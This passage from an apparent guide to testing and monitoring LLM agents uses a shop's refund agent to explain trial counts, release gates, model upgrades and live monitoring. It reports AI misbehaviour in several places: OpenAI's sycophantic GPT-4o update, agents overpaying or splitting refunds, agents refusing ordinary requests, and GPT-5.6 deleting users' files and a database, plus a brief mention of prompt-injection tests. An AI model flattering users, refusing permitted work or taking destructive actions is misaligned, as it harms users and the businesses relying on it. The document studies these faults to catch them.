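Clusters can also consist of separate tasks. If the suite holds twenty variants of one kettle conversation, the agent will probably pass or fail most of them together. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that ignored the grouping. If a suite has such families of tasks, the shop should average over each whole family.

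Running each task several times still reduces the noise from an agent's varying results on the same task. In one of Miller's examples, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More trials can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. With a budget of 400 trials, running 400 different tasks once each would give half the variance of running 100 tasks four times each. But someone has to write the extra 300 tasks, and writing a good task usually costs much more than running a trial.

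Repeats help more in a paired comparison. Pairing already removes much of the noise from some tasks being harder than others, so the remaining noise is often mostly the agent's own variation. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and a model that solves about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question lowers it to 2 to 4.

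Individual task results vary much more from run to run than the average score does. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of test runs gave the same verdict in all three repeats, though the overall scores barely changed. If the kettle task passes one night and fails the next, the shop should run it another ten times before looking for a cause.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce random variation. Miller advises against it because it changes the agent being tested. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview, run in one harness, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

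### How many tasks a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, a team can work out whether its suite is large enough to detect the change it cares about. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If each version takes its own independent tasks, once each, and the threshold is 0.05, the number of tasks per version is roughly

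n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates.

| Change in the true success rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | about 36 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |

A few dozen tasks can detect the large effects of early fixes, but not a change of a few percentage points in the success rate of an agent that already succeeds nine times in ten. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

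A team needs fewer tasks if it tests both versions on the same ones. If the true rate falls from 90% to 85% because 7% of tasks newly fail and 2% newly pass, about 280 tasks are enough to detect the drop. Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks further. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of their 500 coding tasks a team would need to detect a small improvement on that fixed set. At the typical variation they observed, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36, or 18,000 trials per agent.

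Few teams would pay for this, and the shop has little reason to. It can accept that its suite won't detect a one-point change in the overall score, and spend the money on repeated trials of tasks where failure is expensive, such as those near the $100 limit.

### Variation caused by the machines

The computers that run an evaluation can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

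The strict setting shut down an agent's environment whenever it exceeded its memory allowance, even for an instant. The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% under this setting, 2.1% when the limit was three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold limit, the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold limit and no limit, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The agent was using the extra memory to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

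A memory limit can therefore affect which model looks better. On one statistics task, some models first install several large software libraries. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before they start the solution, while a model that codes the mathematics itself can still pass. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on coding leaderboards unless the test conditions are known to match.

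A refund agent needs little memory, but it depends on outside services that may be slow or unavailable. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this. If the shop tests the old version on Sunday night and the new one on Monday morning, slower responses could push several of Monday's conversations past a time limit. The paired test might then give a very low p-value, and the developers would blame the new instructions. The shop should alternate trials of the two versions during the same hours and on the same machines, ideally over several days.

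If an outage in the payment provider's test system makes twenty trials fail together, the harness should repeat the affected tasks for both versions. But developers shouldn't discard every timeout, because an agent that repeats the same search until its time runs out has failed the task. Time limits in the test should match those in the live system, so that an agent too slow for real customers also fails the test.

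Leaving out tasks that are difficult to run can also distort a score. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If the missing problems are harder than average, the score will be too high. When the shop can't run a task for one version of its agent, it should drop that task for the other version too and report how many tasks remain.

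## Regression checks before each release

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Before each release, the team can rerun its regression suite and block the release if the results aren't good enough. The other checks it needs depend on what has changed.

### What can break an agent

| Change | Example of a fault it can cause | Checks to run |
|---|---|---|
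| Prompt edit | A new sentence about fraud makes the agent refer simple cases to staff | Single-step tests, the regression suite and adversarial tests |
| Change to a tool or its schema (the description of its inputs) | The refund tool now expects cents, so the agent refunds 64 cents instead of $64 | Unit tests, replays, single-step tests and every task that uses the tool |
| Retrieval change | After the shop reorganises its policy pages, a search about a broken kettle returns the rules for unwanted gifts | Searches with known right answers, and tasks that depend on the policy |
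| Harness change | A new routine for shortening long conversations drops the result of the identity check | Unit tests, replays and full tasks, including long ones |
| Model upgrade | The new model asks customers for details that the old one looked up | Every test that runs the live model, including the capability suite |
| Silent change at the provider | The agent starts refusing ordinary requests | The regression suite, on a fixed schedule |

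Adding one sentence to a prompt can affect every conversation, yet prompts are among the parts that public projects test least. In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, Amazon Web Services lists as a common mistake the assumption that a prompt edit is harmless because no code changes.

The shop needs to test for silent changes on a schedule because nothing in its own release process will trigger a test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the endpoint, which is the address that software calls. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints at ten providers, which revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over more than four months. The method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next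 words, which not every provider reveals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers to inputs for which even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the output. Neither method shows whether a change matters to customers, so an alarm should start a run of the regression suite.

### Test layers, from cheap to costly

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an agent in layers, starting with cheap tests of single parts and running more expensive tests only if those pass. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and AWS, report that this approach made faults easier to find, but acknowledge that measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing projects with and without such tests.

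**Unit tests with mocked replies.** The cheapest tests don't run the model. A developer writes a reply the model might give and tests how the harness handles it. *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* describes how the payments company Block tests retries, turn limits, and failures that are hard to trigger in a real model this way. The shop could mock a reply requesting a $140 refund and check that the harness passes the tool's refusal back to the model.

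Unit tests are fast, but the live agent can still misbehave. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that passes all its unit tests but runs a web search whenever somebody says hello.

They also cover only the replies that somebody thought to write. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs that appear only when the model replies in a particular way and the harness handles the reply badly. These made up 8.4% of the actively discussed issues reviewed from four popular projects. In 108 of them, the agent carried on normally and produced a plausible but wrong result. In one case, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex summarised a long conversation to save space and left out the edits made so far. The agent then drew up a new plan as if it had just started. Tests of the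 summary routine alone, or of the model alone, could easily miss this bug.

**Replays.** A replay feeds the harness the model replies and tool results from a recorded conversation, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. But a replay of every step can't test a fix. For example, an agent might enter the order number as the refund amount, and the developers might then add a limit to the refund tool. The replay would still show the wrong refund because it supplies the tool's old result instead of running the new code.

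Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, solve this by replaying the model's faulty request and running the tool live. They built six incidents, including a refund like this one. In all six, their tests failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, while full replays failed on both. They then tested 192 small changes to the fixed tools. The tests caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded harmful action through. But the tests could not have caught 110 of those with these recordings, because each recording contains only one input.

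Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together and simulated the model, so their experiment demonstrates how the method works but doesn't measure how many real faults it would find. Replaying recorded replies can't test a new prompt or model, because those replies came from the old prompt and model.

**Single-step tests** run the live model for one decision. A developer fixes the conversation up to that point and checks which tool the agent calls next. Kohl and colleagues do something similar with a prototype assistant for drivers. Scripted replies cover the greeting and a vehicle check, then the real model takes over and must book a tyre change with the right details. Because the test checks the tool call instead of the wording, they can reuse it in several languages.

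The shop could supply a conversation in which the agent has already verified a customer who should get $140 back, then check that the agent's next step isn't a refund. This test takes only one model call, so the shop can repeat it many times. But the developers chose the starting point, and the agent might never reach it on its own. The agent might also issue the refund two steps later, which the test wouldn't catch.

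Teams can run **full tasks in a sandbox**, an isolated test environment like the one the shop built for its kettle task. At Larson's company, full tasks run automatically alongside ordinary code checks whenever a developer proposes a change. Larson explains in *Building an internal agent* that the ordinary checks work well but don't exercise whole workflows, and that a prompt can work badly even when all the code around it is correct. Full tasks test everything together, but they can't reveal how the agent handles a kind of customer or tool failure that the suite doesn't include.

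In **adversarial tests**, someone tries to make the agent break its rules. The shop might simulate a customer who demands two payments of $70, or one who attaches a letter containing instructions for the agent. Known attacks are easy to rerun, but finding new ones takes skilled people or long automated searches, which makes this the most expensive layer. A perfect score means only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

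### How much of the harness tests reach

The test layers that take few resources to run are useful only if they reach the code where agents go wrong. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured this for harness code that depends on the model's output. They count any statement that uses a value from the model, or whose execution depends on one, even indirectly. In the shop's agent, this would cover the code that reads the model's reply and runs the tool it names, but not the code that opens the connection to the database.

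The study covered ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands and OpenClaw. On average, their tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. A test can run a line without checking what it does, so Xiong and colleagues also inserted small faults. The tests caught 34% of them.

Coverage varied widely between projects. Tests ran 93% of the relevant lines in Kimi Code but only 5% in RD-Agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test utilities, which produce valid mock replies and realistic sequences of events. OpenClaw's developers also use many mocks but set them up case by case, and their tests ran 57% of the relevant lines. On average, tests ran 49% of all the lines in a project, so the relevant code was not much worse tested than the rest.

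Gaps in testing were largest where the code depends on what happened earlier. Xiong and colleagues examined 700 points where the code chooses between paths. Tests tried every outcome at 38% of the points that handle tool calls, which have a defined format, compared with 18% for error recovery and 14% for coordinating the agent's work.

Xiong and colleagues then had a language model write new tests, with guidance on what each part of a harness expects from the others. The tests exposed 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of those, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. The agent Browser Use, for example, failed to redact secrets inside nested lists and saved them in its history.

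Generating these tests cost only about $82 in model use, though people had to inspect the failures. The method still misses most bugs. When given the code to test, it found 43 of 250 old bugs that the projects' own tests had not caught, while the better of two general-purpose test generators found two.

### A release gate that developers can live with

Suppose the shop's regression suite has 50 tasks, and the current agent passes each one 99% of the time. The simplest release gate runs every task once and requires all of them to pass. A harmless change has a 0.99^50 chance of passing, or about 60%, so the gate blocks about 40% of such changes. Developers will probably respond by rerunning the gate until it passes, or by ignoring it.

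Larson's evaluations gave mixed results too often to be used to block releases. Larson considered, with some embarrassment, retrying failures and accepting a task that passes "at least once in three tries". The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

| Rule | Harmless changes blocked | Chance of catching a task that has fallen to 50% | Trials for a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each task once; all must pass | 39% | 50% | 50 |
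| Retry failures; block if a task fails three times in a row | below 0.01% | 12.5% | about 51 |
| Run each task once, then rerun any failed task four times; block on a second failure | 2% | 47% | about 52 |
| Run each task five times; block if any task fails twice | 5% | 81% | 250 |

Under the five-trial rule, the chance that a task with a 99% success rate fails at least twice is

1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.001.

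With 50 such tasks, the gate blocks about 5% of harmless changes. If a task's success rate has fallen to 50%, five runs will include at least two failures 81% of the time (26 of the 32 equally likely sequences of passes and failures).

Larson's rule nearly eliminates false blocks, but in seven cases out of eight it misses a task that now fails half the time. The third rule takes about as many runs and catches nearly as much as a single trial does. The last rule catches much more but takes five times as many runs. The shop can reduce that number without changing any verdict by stopping a task after four passes, since a failure in the fifth trial couldn't block the release. Testing a harmless change then takes about 200 trials.

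These figures assume that failures are independent and that the tasks are reliable. If each task passes only 95% of the time, the five-trial rule blocks 68% of harmless changes. A team with results like Larson's should therefore repair its unreliable tasks, or remove them from the gate, before loosening the rule. Even with reliable tasks, the gate rarely catches a small decline in one task, because a task whose pass rate has fallen to 90% fails at least twice in only 8% of cases. Detecting small declines across many tasks requires a paired comparison of the two versions.

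A gate can also send doubtful cases to a person. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant still in internal testing. The gate sets separate thresholds for task success, keeping track of the conversation, speed, safety and citing evidence. It holds a release that narrowly misses a threshold for human review, and rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold. Over 38 runs, it rejected two versions that ordinary software tests would have passed. Both had a task success rate of 100%, but cited evidence in only half of the cases that required it.

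Separate thresholds helped here, because an average would have hidden the missing evidence. But the rejected versions were the first two in the study, and no run led to a review, so the study did not test how the gate handles borderline cases. Its safety threshold of 95% would also let through an agent that failed one safety test in twenty, which is far too lenient for an agent that pays out money.

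### Zero tolerance for dangerous actions

Some mistakes are serious enough that a single case in any trial should block the release until somebody has read the transcript. Examples include paying before verifying a customer's identity and refunding more than $100 on one order.

Only code graders should trigger this rule automatically. If an LLM judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of trials, it would block 92% of releases tested with 250 trials. A person should confirm the judge's reports before they block a release.

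A clean run is also weak evidence that a rare violation won't happen. Suppose the agent splits a payment in one of every 1,000 conversations where a customer pushes for it. A test with 250 such conversations would catch this only 22% of the time. The shop can protect itself better by changing the refund tool to add up all refunds on an order and reject any that would push the total over the limit. The agent then can't overpay, and a unit test can check the tool after every change. Live tests are still necessary for rules that code can't easily enforce, such as never promising a refund the shop won't pay.

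### What to run, and when

Repeated trials can become expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per task. If each complex run costs $5 to $15, one check of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's experiments, which included customer-support and online-shopping agents, cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that price, 250 trials would cost the shop $7.50.

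Bhardwaj recommends adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and using a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the experiments, stopping early reduced the number of trials by 78%. Bhardwaj also counts analysis of old transcripts as a complete saving. Old transcripts can be used to check what an agent has already done, but not what a new prompt will make it do.

Regression checks also take time. Maiorano's runs took a median of about seven minutes, and each additional test added about six seconds. At that rate, 250 trials run in sequence would take 25 minutes, although the shop can run many of them in parallel.

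Companies disagree about how much to run on each change. Block considers live-model tests too expensive, slow and unreliable to run automatically on proposed changes, so its staff start them when needed. AWS, which sells evaluation services, recommends in *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* running the full suite on every change and blocking deployment if any layer fails. Block's approach relies on somebody remembering that a prompt edit needs a live test, while AWS's could mean running 250 trials after someone corrects a spelling mistake in a log message. A tiered schedule avoids both problems.

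| When | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Every code change | Unit tests and replays |
| Every change to a prompt, tool or policy search | The same, plus single-step tests and one trial of each related task, with reruns after a failure |
| Every night | The whole regression suite, once per task |
| Before a release | The regression suite with five trials per task, and the adversarial tests |
| Before a model upgrade | Everything, including the capability suite |

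The nightly run can detect silent changes at the provider, and it builds up a record of how reliable each task is.

### Upgrading the model

Teams can't postpone model upgrades forever, because providers retire old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a company case study, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

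Many teams don't replace a retiring model before it shuts down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected changes in public code that moved applications away from retired models and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Not all of these applications had visibly failed. Among the late changes that Kim's coders checked, 40% repaired a live product and 45% were planned changes that didn't mention a fault. Longer notice seems to help, since only 13% of the changes were late for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Customers of that service had to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

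Only 4.5% of the descriptions attached to these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that resembled a check. Some teams probably test without recording it there, and public code includes many hobby projects. Even so, most of the changes only replaced one model name with another.

A better average score doesn't make such a replacement safe. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Yet 5% to 8.3% of the questions on each benchmark became reliably harder for the model, with its success rate falling by at least 20 points. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so a suite of easy tasks would probably show fewer such drops. The shop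 still needs to check each task's result as well as the average.

The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark by 3.9 points under strict grading. When the grader ignored small differences in format, the drop was 0.04 points. A person might not notice these differences, but they could break a harness that expects an exact format.

Before the old model disappears, the shop should run its suite on it several times and keep the transcripts as a baseline. It can then run the new model with the old prompts, find the tasks that got worse, adjust the prompts and test again. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar procedure at the software company Tursio. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks, though experience from the first attempt must have helped too. Anthropic claims that teams with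 evaluations can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. Anthropic gains when customers adopt its new models quickly, but the claim is plausible because a team with a suite has already written its tests.

As with a judge's rubric, the shop should make its final check on cases that it hasn't used for tuning.

The shop should also avoid upgrading the agent and the LLM judge together, or it won't know which one changed the score. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of models that judge search results can apply different standards from their predecessors, even with the same prompt. The shop can upgrade the judge separately by having the old and new versions grade the same saved transcripts, without running the agent again.

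### Keeping the suite useful

The gate works well only if its tasks are very reliable, so the shop needs more than 20 passes in 20 trials before it moves a task from the capability suite to the regression suite. After 100 passes in 100 trials, the lower end of the 95% interval for the task's pass rate is about 96%. The shop can reach 100 trials by running each promising capability task five times a night for 20 nights.

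The capability suite then needs harder tasks. When an agent passes every task it can reasonably solve, the suite is saturated, and further improvement no longer shows up in the score. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model only one attempt at writing code and missed its gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new evaluation in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic sells the model, but the problem is general. If the shop tests only simple refunds, its scores won't show that a better model is worth the money.

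A regression suite can still be useful when the agent passes nearly every task, but its tasks go out of date. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45, the task in which a customer reports damage on day 31 will start marking correct work as wrong. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns of the opposite problem, that an agent can keep passing an old suite while new kinds of failure reach customers. Someone therefore has to be responsible for maintaining the suite. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the shared software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

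Changes to the suite also affect the score. Maiorano's test set grew from 59 to 133 cases in four weeks, and the success rate drifted down, which Maiorano attributes to the harder cases. The shop can run the old agent on the new tasks to tell whether a lower score comes from harder tasks or a worse agent.

Every result should therefore come with a record of the versions of the model, prompt, harness, tools, policy documents, tasks and graders that produced it. Without this record, the shop may not be able to explain why a score fell or restore the version that worked.

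### Staged rollout and rollback

A version that passes the gate can still fail with real customers, so the shop shouldn't give it all the traffic at once. One precaution is a shadow test, in which the new version receives copies of live requests while the old version answers the customers. This works well for the agent's first reply. After that, customers are responding to the old version, so their messages may not fit what the new version said. The new version also needs a test copy of the refund tool, or some customers will be refunded twice.

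The next step is to let the new version serve a few customers. AWS suggests starting with 5% to 10% of traffic and increasing the share only if quality holds up. If the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day, a 5% share gives the new version 50 of them. A fault that affects 2% of conversations will appear about once a day, but one that affects 1 in 1,000 will take an average of 20 days to appear. A short trial can therefore limit the damage from common faults but miss rare ones.

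If something goes wrong, the shop needs to return to a version that works. AWS recommends marking one version as known-good, because the most recent one may have been live for only an hour. It also suggests automating the rollback so it takes less than five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. A rehearsal can uncover missing permissions or an old prompt that no longer matches the current tools.

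Rolling back a faulty refund agent stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid, so the shop also needs a list of every refund the faulty version issued. Rollback is also impossible once the provider has shut down the old model. A team that upgrades a month before the shutdown has a month in which it can still roll back.

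## Evaluation after release, and faults that earlier checks missed

A release gate tests only the situations somebody thought to include, and only on a copy of the live system. After release, the shop can look for other faults by grading real conversations, collecting complaints, comparing versions on live customers, reading transcripts and setting alerts. These methods can find faults nobody would have written a task for, but usually only after some customers have run into them.

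### Methods for a live system

The shop can run its code checks on every live conversation and, to save money, its LLM judge on a sample. But a judge that works well on prepared tasks can raise mostly false alarms on live traffic, where bad work is rarer. Suppose the shop's agent has improved and now handles 95% of conversations well. The judge from the earlier example flags 70% of bad conversations and 6% of good ones. In a sample of 1,000, it flags 35 of the 50 bad conversations and 57 of the 950 good ones, so about three flags in five are wrong. The flags are still useful, because 38% of the flagged conversations are bad, compared with 5% of the whole sample, so a manager who reads the flagged ones will find mistakes nearly eight times as fast as by reading conversations at random.

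Customers can report problems that nobody anticipated, and their reports are more useful if developers can trace each one to what the system did. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse, though the team had seen no sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers follow a conversation through the system, down to the hardware that ran the model. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Most customers never send feedback, so the shop should also watch what they do. For example, someone who writes again about the same order within a week probably didn't get what they needed the first time.

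An A/B test can measure results like this one directly. Anthropic warns that such tests take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed. Suppose 10% of customers write again under the old version and 8% under the new one. By the earlier formula, if the shop splits traffic evenly, it needs about 3,200 conversations per version to detect the difference reliably. At 1,000 conversations a day, this takes about a week. If the new version gets only 5% of the traffic, the test takes about a month.

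Alerts are faster because they depend on simple numbers such as cost per conversation, turns per conversation and the share of tool calls that return an error. A jump in turns might mean the agent has started asking customers for details it could look up, but none of these numbers measures whether a refund was correct.

An alert's threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop's refund tool normally fails in 1% of its 300 calls a day. If the shop sets the alert to go off at nine failures in a day, chance alone will trigger it about once every nine months. If the failure rate triples, the alert has a 54% chance of going off on any given day, and a 79% chance of going off within two days. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

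Many errors come from outside the agent. Datadog, a monitoring company, based its *State of AI Engineering* on data from more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of these customers' calls to language models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding a provider's rate limit. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those errors. The shop should count these errors separately, or it may look for a fault in its prompts when the provider is short of capacity. An agent that keeps retrying adds to the load, so Datadog recommends ending the loop once the agent has used a set number of calls or tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

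### How many transcripts to read

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that at least one of *n* random transcripts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How common the fault is | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of conversations | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of conversations | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
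| 0.1% of conversations | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If a manager reads 300 random transcripts and finds no case of a particular fault, the shop can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in less than about 1% of conversations. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts.

If a team reads 100 transcripts a week, a fault in 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of them within three weeks. By then, the fault will have affected about 210 customers if the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day. The reader also has to recognise the fault, and a polite, well-explained refund for the wrong order is easy to miss.

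Noticing that a known fault has become more common is much harder than seeing it once. To reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the shop would need to compare about 2,300 transcripts from before the change with as many from after it. Few teams will read that many, so code checks are better suited to this job.

Targeted sampling finds rare faults with much less reading. Suppose the agent splits a payment in one of every 500 conversations, always with a customer who is owed more than $100, and such customers make up 4% of traffic. The fault occurs in 5% of their conversations. A random sample of 100 transcripts has an 18% chance of including a case, while a sample of 100 from this group has a 99% chance. To estimate the rate across all traffic, the shop multiplies the rate in the group by the group's share: 5% × 4% = 0.2%.

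Sometimes a team doesn't know which group to examine until it counts how often a symptom occurs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The habit didn't cause the drop in evaluation scores that often reveals a bug. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI counted the model's verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since launch.

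After ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins got worse with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. This helped OpenAI find the cause, which was that training for that personality rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. The shop could count wrong refunds by product type or payment method in the same way.

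Sampling is a poor defence against a fault that is extremely rare and very damaging. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. A week later, users began to report that it had deleted their data. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* describes one user who lost almost all the files on a Mac and another who lost a production database. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to use the home directory setting to define a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

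Sottiaux said such accidental deletions happen "extremely rarely" and promised a detailed post-mortem (Slashdot, *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, 2026). If a fault occurs in one of every million sessions, a team that reads 10,000 random transcripts has a 1% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's planned remedies included safer permission settings and more safeguards in the harness, which can prevent a kind of deletion that nobody has seen before.

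### Privacy limits

Customers' conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes more sensitive information, so a company can't let every developer read them. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic says its engineers had only limited access to users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users had not reported, so they couldn't examine the interactions they needed to find several bugs.

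Some checks don't require anyone to read a conversation. The shop can find refunds above $100 from order numbers and amounts alone. Datadog estimated how many tokens its customers used by counting characters and dividing by four, so it didn't have to collect sensitive text. For checks that do require reading, the shop could limit access to a few support managers and use software to remove names and card numbers before they read anything.

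### From a live failure to a regression task

Suppose a customer paid for a $64 kettle with a $20 voucher and $44 on a card. The kettle arrives cracked, and the agent refunds the full $64 to the card, though the shop's policy is to return the $20 as a voucher. The agent passed every task in the test suite because none of them involves a voucher.

A manager who finds this transcript should first search the refund records for other orders with vouchers, because the same mistake has probably cost the shop money before. The developers then rebuild the case in the test environment, with an invented customer but the same prices and payment methods. They write down the required outcome, a $44 refund to the card and a new $20 voucher, and run the version of the agent that made the mistake.

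When developers test an agent on a task that reproduces a fault found after release, it may well pass the first time. If the agent makes the mistake in only 10% of trials, the developers need 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They need a similar number of trials without the mistake from the corrected version before they can trust the fix. They can then add the task to the regression suite.

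ZURB's *Intercom's Fin scores thousands of test chats pass/fail* describes how Fin, a customer-support agent, lets users group real conversations by theme, such as refunds or tone, and rerun the whole group after a change. At Intercom's scale, a 1% regression affects thousands of conversations.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Some developers publish post-mortems, which explain what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner. One of the most detailed concerns a chatbot, not an agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,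 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding and of the model's personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. The few people who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues. OpenAI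 chose the good results over the testers' doubts and launched the update.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that learns to win approval by flattery will do well on a test that counts approval. The shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction alone, since few customers object to a refund that is too large.

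OpenAI spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also decided that behavioural faults, including hallucination and deception, could block a launch. Previously, it had used its evaluations of those two faults more to track progress. It committed to act on testers' judgements even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early test for users who want to give feedback.

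Giving testers' concerns more weight is sensible, but it may delay good releases. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. A team whose testers are uneasy about an update could ask them for examples and spend a day turning those into a small evaluation.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude's responses became worse for some users. Anthropic traced this to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

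On 5 August, the company's servers began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how the system distributed its load made the problem much worse on 29 August, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong machines. A user who reached the wrong machine once was likely to return to it, so some people were affected much more than others. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong machine.

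On 25 August, a faulty configuration made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of lower quality for Opus 4.1 in a status notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

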